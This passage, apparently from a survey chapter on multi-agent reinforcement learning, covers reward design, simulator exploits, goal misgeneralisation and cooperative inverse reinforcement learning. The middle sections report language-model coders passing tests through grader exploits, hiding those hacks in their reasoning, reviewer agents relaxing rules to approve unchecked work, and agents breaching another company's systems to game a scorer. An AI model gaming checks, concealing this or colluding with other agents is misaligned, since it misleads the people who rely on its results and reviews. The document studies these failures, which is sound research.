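Ordinary teams issued between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, still above the limit. Refusing surplus commands didn't reduce progress on the task. In an earlier trial, a similar guard made no difference because it counted a different quantity than the evaluation did, which is the same kind of mistake as choosing a bad proxy. These are small samples from one task and one model, and Heng didn't train the agents on a reward for staying within the limit.

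Such a reward would have its own problems. Suppose G includes a penalty of 100 for exceeding the budget of 10. If two agents spend 6 each, removing either one brings the total down to 6, so each difference reward contains the full penalty. If three agents spend 6 each, removing one still leaves 12, so the penalty cancels out of every agent's difference reward even though the team has overspent by more. This is consistent with factoredness, because no agent could have kept the team within the limit by itself. But the penalty signal can vanish when the violation is worst, a problem that a quota or an enforced limit avoids.

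### Braess's paradox and the people served

A traffic example makes the conflict between local and team goals easy to calculate. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (Tumer and Wolpert, 1999) describes two routes between two towns. Each route has a narrow stretch, where the cost to each traveller is 10x when x travellers use it, and a wide stretch, where the cost is 50 + x. When six travellers split evenly between the routes, each has a total cost of 30 + 53 = 83.

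A new road then links the routes, so that a traveller can use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. The delay on the link is 10 + x. A lone traveller's total delay falls from 61 to 31. But when six travellers each look for their own fastest path, they settle with two on each of the three paths, so four use each narrow stretch. The total delay is 40 + 52 = 92 on an old route and 40 + 12 + 40 = 92 on the new path. The new road has made everyone worse off, which is known as Braess's paradox.

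The first traveller to switch to the new road would lower their own cost from 83 to 81. The switch would add 10 to the cost of each of the three travellers already on the second narrow stretch and subtract 1 for each of the two left on the wide stretch. The others' combined cost would therefore rise by 28, and the group's total by 26. Individual costs add up to the total here, but they aren't factored, because a traveller can lower their own cost while raising the total. A difference reward would count the full increase of 26 against the traveller, who would then have no incentive to switch.

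Tumer and Wolpert gave simulated network routers an approximate version of this reward. In one network with four units of traffic, adding a link raised the average cost from 72.0 to 87.4 when each router took the lowest-cost path for its own traffic. When routers learned from the new reward, the cost rose only from 72.3 to 73.4, but an exact calculation sometimes made the decision for them. Without that calculation, they did about as well as the routers that took lowest-cost paths in this network, and worse in a larger one.

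This solution works for routers because they have no interests of their own. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, object that it may not suit people in self-driving cars, who want to shorten their own commute rather than the city's average. In their example with four drivers, a new road raises the average commute from 65 minutes to 80. Giving every car the goal of lowering the city's average could prevent this, but a passenger might then have to take a slower route for the benefit of strangers. The best arrangement in the bar problem is an extreme case, since it leaves 132 agents in an overcrowded bar so that 36 others can enjoy themselves.

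Kwon and colleagues keep the individual goals and let agents take on part of each other's losses. They also replace the average commute with other targets, such as less inequality between drivers or lower emissions. Reaching these targets sometimes made individuals worse off, but in the traffic example, training on commute time and inequality together produced a shorter average commute than training on commute time alone. The method needs agents with different goals. Sharing losses has no effect if every car already has the same objective, because any weighted average of their objectives is that same objective.

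## The training environment as a stand-in for the world

Suppose the warehouse designers now have a reward that measures exactly what they want and a good way to divide it between the robots. Every joint policy still has two returns under that reward, one in the simulator and one on the real floor, and training optimizes only the simulator return.

For example, robots that take corners at full speed might deliver 12 parcels an hour on a dry floor but none on a wet one, where they slide into the shelves. Robots that slow down deliver 10 an hour on either floor. If the simulated floor is always dry, training favours speeding. If the real floor is wet a fifth of the time, speeding delivers 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 parcels an hour on average, which is worse than slowing down. The reward is correct in both settings, and the mistake is in the simulator's transition rule P.

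A training environment can differ from the world in its rules, include too few of the world's situations, or pair the agents with teammates unlike those they will work with after training.

### Faulty rules

Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from an insufficiently constrained environment. With a flawed reward, agents stay within the intended rules but collect points for the wrong thing, as the StarCraft teams did with the shields. Designers usually respond by changing what they reward. In an insufficiently constrained environment, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or omission lets agents earn it without doing the task, so designers usually fix the bug or add the missing rule.

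Suppose the warehouse simulator stops robots from overlapping with shelves by moving any overlapping robot to the nearest free square. A robot that presses into a shelf at the right angle may come out on the other side and save a detour of 20 steps. Its parcels arrive intact and on time in the simulator, so even a reward that counts deliveries perfectly reinforces the trick, although the same move in a real warehouse would make the robot ram the shelf.

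The StarCraft agents found a gap of this kind. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the reward was rising and the researchers thought the teams were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's own script then took over the units and fought quite competently, and the team received the reward for the results.

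The researchers changed the boundary so that the script no longer intervened. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as a problem with the reward, so which of their two categories a behaviour falls into depends partly on how it is fixed. Dharna and colleagues say this exploit came after the shield fix, but Foerster places it in the first experiments without reward shaping, so the order is uncertain.

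In StarCraft II, an idle unit fights back automatically when attacked, so a team that had learned to stand still could earn points for damage its agents hadn't chosen to deal. For their benchmark, Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced the learning team's units with copies that don't fight back automatically, and left the enemy's units unchanged.

A faulty rule can also affect agents that don't exploit it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, every hider earned 1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned anything.

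In early versions the floor had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it endlessly. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for straying too far. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent gripping it.

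The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more, so they had learned to share the work. But much of this work would be pointless in a room where nobody can ride a box, so the bug had shaped the hiders' teamwork even though they never used it.

Programmers can correct a rule they wrote, but some simulators are neural networks that learned their rules from recordings. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever shooting a fireball. No such moves exist in the real game. A learned model is usually wrong in situations far from its training data, and optimisation can lead the agent into those situations. Proxy rewards failed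 in a similar way when training moved policies away from the behaviour under which the proxy had tracked the true goal.

Training on real equipment doesn't fully solve the problem, because the laboratory may differ from the place of use. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical circuit to generate a steady 25 kHz signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that scored almost perfectly by amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, so it would have had little to amplify in a building without them.

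### Too few starting conditions

On each of the original StarCraft maps, the same units always start in the same places. Suppose the simulated warehouse likewise opens every day with the same ten parcels on the same shelves, and nothing in it happens by chance. If the robots repeat the same moves, the state at each step is the same every day, so the sensors give a robot no information it couldn't work out from the clock. A fixed list of moves can then do as well as any policy. But if a real parcel is one shelf further along, a robot following the list reaches for the wrong shelf.

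An open-loop policy plays back actions without responding to what the agent observes, while a closed-loop policy does respond. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) used this difference to test the original benchmark. They trained teams with QMIX and with MAPPO, a method that directly adjusts how likely each agent is to take each action. Closed-loop agents received their usual observations plus the time step. Open-loop agents received only the time step and their own number in the team, although the learning algorithm could still use the full state during training. If the battles required agents to react to what they observed, the open-loop teams should have lost.

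| Open-loop result | Battles |
|---|---|
| MAPPO won as often as with observations | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same army; 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same army; two others |
| MAPPO did much worse than with observations but still had a high win rate | 27 Marines against 30 |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings |
| Neither method learned a good policy | 5 Marines against 6; 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots; 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings; 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots |

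The open-loop agents did have some information about their enemies. The benchmark gives every agent a list of its available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only if that enemy is within range. An open-loop agent could use this list to tell when an enemy had come close, so the results may somewhat overstate how well a team can perform when it knows only the time step.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues hid all information about the two armies and trained a network to reproduce the returns that trained QMIX teams predicted. For most of a battle, the network's typical error was 5 to 10% of the average prediction. A high win rate on many of the original maps therefore showed that a team had found a good sequence of actions, which can be hard in itself, but not that it could react to a different battle.

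The new benchmark, SMACv2, draws the units and starting positions at random for each battle. In some battles the two armies start as mirror images, and in others the enemy surrounds the learning team. The units also have more realistic sight and attack ranges. Open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps.

Newer methods still find these battles harder. *MAGIC* (2026) reports these average win rates over five training runs:

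| Method | Original map, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | SMACv2, 5 random Protoss units on each side |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.4% | 36.8% |
| MAPPO | 94.1% | 47.5% |
| MAGIC | 97.8% | 66.5% |

The two tasks differ in units as well as randomness, so the gap doesn't measure what happens when someone moves a finished policy from one to the other.

SMACv2 also draws units with the same probabilities in training and testing, so the agents are tested on new battles of a familiar kind, against the same scripted opponent. *MARPO* (2025) attributes overfitting, in which agents learn the peculiarities of their training tasks and do badly on others, to the limited variety of opponents in the original benchmark. Random starting positions don't make the opponents more varied.

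Ellis and colleagues found another simplification, which is that the agents needed little information from each other. In the original battles, units can see further than they can shoot and start close together, so each agent sees most of what it needs. The researchers therefore added a harder version in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle. Teams of six nearly solved some battles against five enemies when every agent could see normally, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only one agent could see each enemy. A team that trains with nearly identical views may never learn to make up for what its members can't see.

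Random starts can also make the proxy reward less reliable. SMACv2 keeps the original rewards for damage and kills. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method earned slightly higher returns than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about equally often. This could happen if a team deals more damage in battles it still loses. The paper argues that return is the better measure when the two disagree, because the algorithm is meant to maximise return. That makes sense for comparing learning algorithms, but designers who want to win battles still need the win rate.

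### Teammates from another training run

For each robot, its partner's behaviour is part of the environment. A robot can come to rely on a partner that always keeps left, just as it can come to rely on a floor that is always dry. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without any practice together.

Researchers often study coordination with unfamiliar partners using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers and try to build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two agents that train together and settle on "blue" as a signal to play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. This helps them score well together, but a partner from another training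 run won't know what the signal means.

The aisle example shows how much this can reduce deliveries. The robots deliver 10 parcels if both keep left, 6 if both keep right and none if they jam. Suppose half of all training runs end with each convention. Robots that trained together then deliver 8 parcels on average, which is their self-play score. Their cross-play score is the average when we pair robots from separate runs of the same training method. These pairs both keep left a quarter of the time, both keep right a quarter of the time, and jam otherwise, so they average (10 + 6) ÷ 4 = 4 parcels.

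In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hanabi agents trained with a method called SAD coordinated well with their training partners but failed with every other SAD agent. Every run used the same reward, rules and algorithm, so the agents clashed because each pair had learned different conventions. The two language models trained on different driving rules clashed in the same way.

Other-Play makes arbitrary codes less useful during training. Renaming the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so the method can randomly give two partners different colour names. If one agent's "blue" may be the other's "red", they can't use "blue" to mean the leftmost card and must rely on hints that still make sense after the renaming. Cross-play scores improved significantly. But designers must first know which parts of a task are interchangeable, and conventions can differ in other ways.

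Cross-play is only a rough substitute for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, as *Other-Play* notes. Agents trained with the same algorithm may share habits that a person or a different program lacks. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) raises this objection and presents R3D2, an agent that can play several versions of Hanabi and cooperate with agents trained on other versions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust zero-shot methods are to implementation details. If two companies shared a warehouse floor and each used a well-tested robot from a different supplier, they could not tell from either supplier's self-play score whether the robots could pass each other in an aisle. Altmann and colleagues' agents, which had practised alone, got stuck at a doorway for a similar reason.

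### The agent that kept following its partner

An agent can fail with a new partner without appearing confused. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that moved through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It had to visit the spheres in an order that changed randomly between episodes. It received positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for a wrong one, and it could observe these rewards.

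During training, a scripted partner sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and it could disappear partway through an episode. The agent earned no reward for following the partner, although a separate training signal taught it to predict the partner's position. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone, and it typically visited the spheres in the correct order on its first try.

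For the test, the researchers replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order and never disappeared. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, collecting negative rewards, and did far worse than a random policy. The agent still steered around obstacles skilfully. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck.

Shah and colleagues call the first result goal misgeneralisation. They say it occurs when an agent in a new setting has the abilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits some other goal instead. They count an agent as having an ability if a little extra training would bring it out. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. The upside-down agent was completely disoriented, so its failure doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation.

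The reward in this experiment was correct, but as long as the partner was present and always right, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow the partner" led to the same actions and the same return. The two policies would have had different returns only with a partner that made mistakes, and the training environment didn't contain one. This failure differs from reward hacking, where the reward itself favours the unwanted policy.

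Training episodes that are too short can cause the same problem. In another experiment, an agent on a grid earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it without a shield. A shielded agent destroyed any monster that ran into it. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In tests lasting 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting the now-useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained for 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained for the full 200.

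More varied training can therefore help, and sometimes a little extra variety is enough. In a video game where the coin had always been at the far right of the level, an agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored coins placed elsewhere. After training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, it could collect them anywhere. For the partner-following agent, the proposed remedy is to train with a wider range of partners. Designers still have to guess which fixed features of the training environment will change in the world. Shah and colleagues caution that they built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They didn't build the partner-following agent for this purpose, but it wasn't learning in a team with a shared reward, because its partner was a script and it earned reward only for its own visits.

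### Is reward what the agent aims at?

The partner-following agent could observe its negative rewards and still didn't change its behaviour. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* gives a general account that fits this behaviour. It argues that we shouldn't assume a trained agent seeks reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent's network led to the rewarded action. The result may be an agent that follows partners or carries parcels to doors without representing reward or seeking more of it.

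Once a warehouse robot has been trained, its designers can delete the code that computes the reward, and the robot will go on delivering parcels as before. To predict what it will do in a new situation, they need to know which behaviours the reward reinforced in training. Asking which action would earn the most reward can give the wrong answer, as it does for the agent behind the bad partner.

One reply is that training keeps the policies that get more reward, however they work internally. Over enough varied situations, simple habits will sometimes miss reward that a more flexible policy would collect. Training may then produce an agent that works out how to obtain reward, or something closely tied to it. Shah and colleagues speculate about a programming assistant that learns to pursue human clicks on the "merge" button, which accepts its code, instead of writing useful software. The shield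 farming and box riding show that training can find high-reward behaviour that no designer had in mind, but gradually reinforced habits could produce both, so neither example establishes what the agents were aiming at.

The choice of algorithm also complicates the argument. MAPPO makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. A QMIX agent instead picks the action with the highest estimated value, and training fits these estimates to the team's future reward, so in that sense a prediction of reward guides its choices. But the prediction was learned in the training environment and may be wrong elsewhere, so a QMIX agent can also keep doing something that no longer earns reward.

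If Turner is right, we need to be careful about what we mean by calling reward a proxy. Shah and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective they write down, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. For the warehouse, these might be undamaged parcels delivered on time, a reward of 1 per delivery, and "follow the other robot to the door". Reward is a proxy in the sense that the design objective stands in for the ideal one, but this doesn't imply that the robots will pursue the design objective in the world.

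The definitions of hackable and correlated proxies are unaffected, because they compare the returns of policies and don't refer to what an agent wants. Predictions that assume an agent will seek out the highest proxy reward are less secure. Suppose the designers give the plain bonus for lifting a parcel, but in training the robots never happen to put one down and lift it again. The bonus can't reinforce that loop unless the robots discover it in a longer training run, even though the loop would yield more reward than delivering.

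## How reward hacking spreads within a team

A single learner has to come across an exploit before training can reinforce it. In a team, one agent can find the exploit and the others can copy it from that agent's work. Agents that share a score may also gain by helping each other raise it without doing the task.

### Copying an exploit from a teammate

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model that cheats on programming tasks can lead other models to cheat. The models wrote Python solutions to hard competition problems, and a standard testing program graded them. Passing the tests was a hackable proxy for solving the problem, because the program ran whatever a model submitted, including code that interfered with the grading. A submission could end the test early with a success signal,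 return an object that counted as equal to any answer, or include a settings file that turned failed results into passes.

The researchers also built a stricter grader that blocked these exploits. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the three exploits, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones. They checked 400 such submissions by hand, and all were hacks.

To produce cheating agents, the researchers trained four open-weight models on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described the exploits and labeled them misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, they used reinforcement learning on 1,461 problems, with a reward for passing the ordinary tests. All four models began to hack, although their instructions at this stage didn't mention the exploits. Versions trained without the documents rarely passed any tests, which suggests that the reward reinforced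 behavior the models had already learned about.

Two of the trained models then served as sources: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which mostly used the settings file, and Gemma-3-12B, which mostly ended the test early. Fourteen models without this training served as targets. Each target worked on 163 new problems after seeing 3, 5 or 10 of a source's passing submissions to other problems, presented as the team's earlier solutions. In a separate test, the source wrote a plan in plain language and the target wrote the code. The table shows how often some of the targets hacked after seeing 10 submissions, or in a single attempt at following a plan from the Qwen source.

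| Target | Settings-file code | Early-exit code | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 16.0% |

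Targets almost never hacked without this exposure. No target hacked in more than 2.1% of its submissions when the example code came from versions of the sources trained without the documents or without the reinforcement learning, and none hacked at all when an ordinary model wrote the plans.

Hu and colleagues suggest that targets copied the settings file more often than a bare command to quit because the file looks like reusable testing equipment, while the command looks unrelated to the problem. A low copying rate can mean different things. Llama 3.3 almost never copied an exploit from code but often followed a plan that contained one, so it may have failed to recognise the exploit in the code. After seeing the settings-file code, GPT-5.5 hacked in only 0.4% of its first submissions. But when the researchers returned the error messages and let it revise for up to eight rounds, it hacked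 at least once on 24.9% of the problems it had failed at first.

Exploits also spread through a shared memory, where a source and a target recorded their submissions and test results after each problem. With the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 28.7% of its submissions in this setup, and GPT-5.5 hacked in none.

The false passes also led several models that assigned problems to a team of four coders to choose the hacking agent more often than an honest version of it. More precise credit assignment, which COSAC aims for, wouldn't correct this, because a false pass does raise the measured score.

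### When copying grows and when it dies out

Another experiment used chains of six targets, all running the same model. The first target in each chain saw the source's code, and each later target instead saw the previous target's passing submissions as examples. On the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually diluted the hacks. On problems that the target model could solve honestly no more than half the time, hacking persisted in several chains and grew in some.

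Hu and colleagues derive a simple condition for growth. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing submissions of one agent, and suppose that x is small. If the next agent sees k of these submissions, the chance that one of them is a hack is about kx. Let θ be the probability that the agent hacks after seeing one hack, and u the probability that it solves a problem honestly when it has seen none. Each attempt then produces about kxθ hacks and u honest passes, so the share of hacks in the next round is about

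next share = (kθ/u) · x

Hacking grows from a low level if kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five submissions (k = 5) and θ is 0.1. If the agent solves 80% of the problems honestly (u = 0.8), the ratio is about 0.6, and a 1% share of hacks falls to 0.6%. If it solves only 20%, the ratio is 2.5, and the share rises to 2.5%. The formula assumes that agents hack only after seeing a hack, so it doesn't cover independent discovery.

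The copied code also changed as it passed from agent to agent. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that began with the Gemma code, later agents more often added comments to justify ending the test, and another model rated these comments increasingly persuasive. After seeing ten submissions from the sixth agent in such a chain, Qwen3-235B hacked 87.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% after seeing the original Gemma code. The comments may not be the only reason for the increase, because later agents also placed the exploit inside otherwise normal code.

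Reviewing code before anyone else sees it can stop the growth. If a reviewer blocks nine hacks in ten and lets every genuine solution through, the ratio of 2.5 falls to 0.25. If the reviewer also blocks half of the genuine solutions, the ratio falls only to 0.5. In the experiments, all the reviewing models reduced the number of hacks that got through, but they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of them accepted more hacks when shown that a submission had passed the ordinary tests.

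Only the source agents learned to hack through reinforcement learning. The target agents copied what they saw during a task, with no change to their parameters and no team reward. A team reward would presumably reinforce a copied exploit like any other action that raises the score, but this experiment didn't test that.

### What the agents wrote about their exploits

The models wrote brief reasoning before their code. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared this reasoning with each confirmed hack and recorded whether it acknowledged the exploit, left it out, or presented it as legitimate, for example as a security measure.

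In their reasoning, the two Qwen models left out or disguised about 30% of their hacks. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 99.6% of its hacks and Gemma-3-12B for all of them, with Gemma nearly always writing as if it were solving the problem normally. Training rewarded passing the tests and formatting the reasoning correctly, not concealment, and did not require the reasoning to match the code. A human labeller agreed with the judge on 93.3% of 150 Qwen-14B cases but called somewhat fewer of them deceptive.

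Hu and colleagues also ran a version where the instructions described the exploits directly. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B acknowledged 98% of its hacks when the instructions invited hacking, but only 2% when they neither invited nor forbade it. When the instructions forbade hacking, the model still learned to hack, though later and somewhat less often, and it acknowledged 0.7% of its hacks. By contrast, the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B acknowledged 97.7% of its hacks under the neutral instructions but none under the prohibition, while Gemma still acknowledged 88.6% under the prohibition.

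The smaller Qwen model could still identify the exploits. It labeled the commands reward hacks when the researchers asked about someone else's submission, but more often described the same commands as preventing reward hacking when they asked about its own planned submission. Asking a model whether a trick is wrong may therefore reveal little about how it will explain its own use of the trick.

### A designer that gains by favouring one player

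In the coding experiments, the source didn't gain when a target copied it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called PAIRED in which two agents do gain by helping each other. The system is meant to train one agent, the learner, on varied levels that are difficult but possible. A designer agent creates each level, and both the learner and a rival, included for comparison, attempt it.

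If U_rival and U_learner are the players' returns on a level, the three rewards are:

- Designer: U_rival − U_learner
- Rival: U_rival − U_learner
- Learner: U_learner − U_rival

The gap between the players stands in for regret, which is how far the learner falls short of the best possible return on that level. Researchers rarely know the best possible return, so they use the rival's return instead. With made-up returns, the designer would earn:

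| Level | Rival | Learner | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy for both | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Possible, but the learner hasn't mastered it | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Easy for the rival, impossible for the learner | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The designer gains nothing from impossible levels or from levels that both players find easy. It gains most from levels that the rival can solve and the learner can't yet, which are the levels the researchers want. In mazes, both players face the same walls, so walls that make a level impossible for the learner also make it impossible for the rival. In these tests, learners trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained with earlier methods.

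The last row of the table becomes possible if the designer can treat the players differently. The designer and the rival receive the same reward, so they form a small team. Their shared reward rises by one point for each point the designer adds to the rival's return or takes from the learner's.

Dharna and colleagues report that this seems to have happened when the researchers tried PAIRED on a simulated robot. In that version, the designer applied forces during play by changing a joint's resistance. It appeared to tell the two players apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the learner and making the task easier for the rival. This widened the gap in returns, but the gap no longer measured regret because the players faced different conditions, and the training didn't work.

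The researchers did not establish how the designer distinguished the players. The players may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current position revealed which one was in control. The rival may even have learned to return to positions that the designer could recognise. The rewards explain why the designer gained by favouring the rival, but it is unknown whether the rival helped the designer identify it.

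### Reviewers that stop checking

A shared score can also weaken one agent's check on another. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two language-model agents that each solve a task and then accept or reject the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. The logs run to thousands of characters, but in the main test the agents can send only about 1,000, so the rule requires them to reject.

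Each agent receives this reward:

R = 10 × (number of verdicts that match whether the work was correct)

The agents solve about 87% of their tasks. An agent that doesn't check the log therefore earns 8.7 on average by accepting and 1.3 by rejecting. Since both agents receive the full reward, an agent that accepts blindly also raises its partner's reward. The score depends on whether the verdict was right, regardless of whether anyone checked the work.

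No agent accepted work without the log in the first of ten rounds, but every agent had done so by the sixth. The agents remembered earlier rounds, and after being told that their rejections were wrong, they often wrote notes to themselves that relaxed the rule requiring the log. Both agents accepted unchecked work in 65.0% of rounds. Most of the work was correct, but 10.5% of all verdicts in this test approved faulty work.

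Luo and colleagues then trained the model on a different reward. An agent lost 1 point for accepting work without the log and earned 0 for rejecting it, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, the agent earned 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. They also rewarded agents for solving their own tasks. After this training, both agents accepted unchecked work in 1.0% of rounds, and their success on their own tasks barely changed. This remedy requires a way to confirm that the evidence arrived, and the test covered only one kind of review game.

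In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a similar game to study what sustains such behaviour. Three models, each playing both roles, continued from 15 saved histories apiece. After a notice that rewards had stopped, pairs still accepted each other's unchecked work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds for the three models respectively. Erasing both agents' memories at that point ended the behaviour in every case.

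The effect of replacing one agent depended on the reward. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted unchecked work, even though its partner often did, so talking to the partner wasn't enough to pass the habit on. With the reward still in place, the pair went back to accepting each other's work unchecked within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs. Allowing the agents to send complete logs ended the problem without erasing anything. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, the agents accepted it in 2 of 135 cases.

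In both studies, the agents learned the behavior from feedback kept in memory, while their parameters stayed fixed. Luo and colleagues argue that training on the same score would reinforce it.

### An early map of multi-agent failures

Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which predates all of these experiments, describes five classes of failure that can occur when several agents each optimise an imperfect measure of their own goal. The table pairs each class with the closest cases from later work. The pairings are a matter of judgement, and some are loose.

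| Class | What happens | Closest later case |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents' separate actions add up to a harmful change that at least one of them didn't anticipate | Heng's teams of language models exceeded a shared limit on commands |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Models trained on different driving rules failed to clear a path |
| Adversarial optimisation | One agent seeks out situations that another handles badly | PAIRED's designer applied stronger forces to the learner |
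| Input spoofing and filtering | An agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence | Hacked code reached other coders marked as passing |
| Goal co-option | An agent changes the system that another relies on, such as its reward or its outputs | A submitted settings file changed the test results |

Coordination failure has the clearest match in Manheim's accidental steering, where agents can together cross a threshold that none could cross alone. His example is overfishing, where each group sees only its local catch until the whole fish population collapses. Heng's teams fit this description less well because they went over the limit even when they could see the running total.

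Spoofing and co-option are weaker matches. Manheim uses these terms for an opponent deceiving or taking control of a victim, but the hacking coders were earning a reward from a faulty grader, and the other agents happened to read their work.

He acknowledges that his list leaves out cases where several agents coordinate to manipulate a system. The designer and the rival in PAIRED may be an example, depending on what the rival did. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of August findings by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass unsolvable tasks. The incident happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't show what a team reward would cause in training.

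## Inferring the goal instead of fixing the reward

In the examples so far, the designers wrote a reward and the learning algorithm maximised it as written. When StarCraft agents farmed shields, someone had to notice the mistake and correct the reward by hand. Another approach is to build agents that treat the goal as unknown and look for evidence about it in what people do, which of two results they prefer, or even the reward they wrote down.

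Inverse reinforcement learning uses the first kind of evidence. It infers which reward would make a person's observed behaviour the best choice. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two problems with this. First, a robot that watches people in the morning may conclude that coffee is rewarding and seek it for itself, which nobody wants. Second, the method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, but someone who knows that a robot is watching may do better to slow down and show it where the spare coffee is.

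### The assistance game

Their alternative is a game for a human and a robot who share one reward, although only the human knows what it is. Researchers call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or an assistance game. It consists of:

- S, the set of states.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the transition rule.
- Θ, the set of possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants.
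- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each θ.
- γ, the discount factor.

The human observes θ at the start, while the robot knows only the probabilities in P₀. At every step, both see the state and each other's actions. The robot's policy can depend on those states and actions but not on the rewards, so the robot can't infer θ from its rewards.

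The robot's reward depends on θ, so it benefits from learning θ. The human benefits from teaching it, because the robot's later actions also count towards the human's reward. The designers therefore don't have to add a bonus for learning or teaching.

In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

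Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects such an expert infers that θ is below 0.5, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's items by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1. In the best joint policy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

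Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, using a program to play the human. When the program chose its route to be informative, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and acted on it more successfully than when the program took the most rewarding route.

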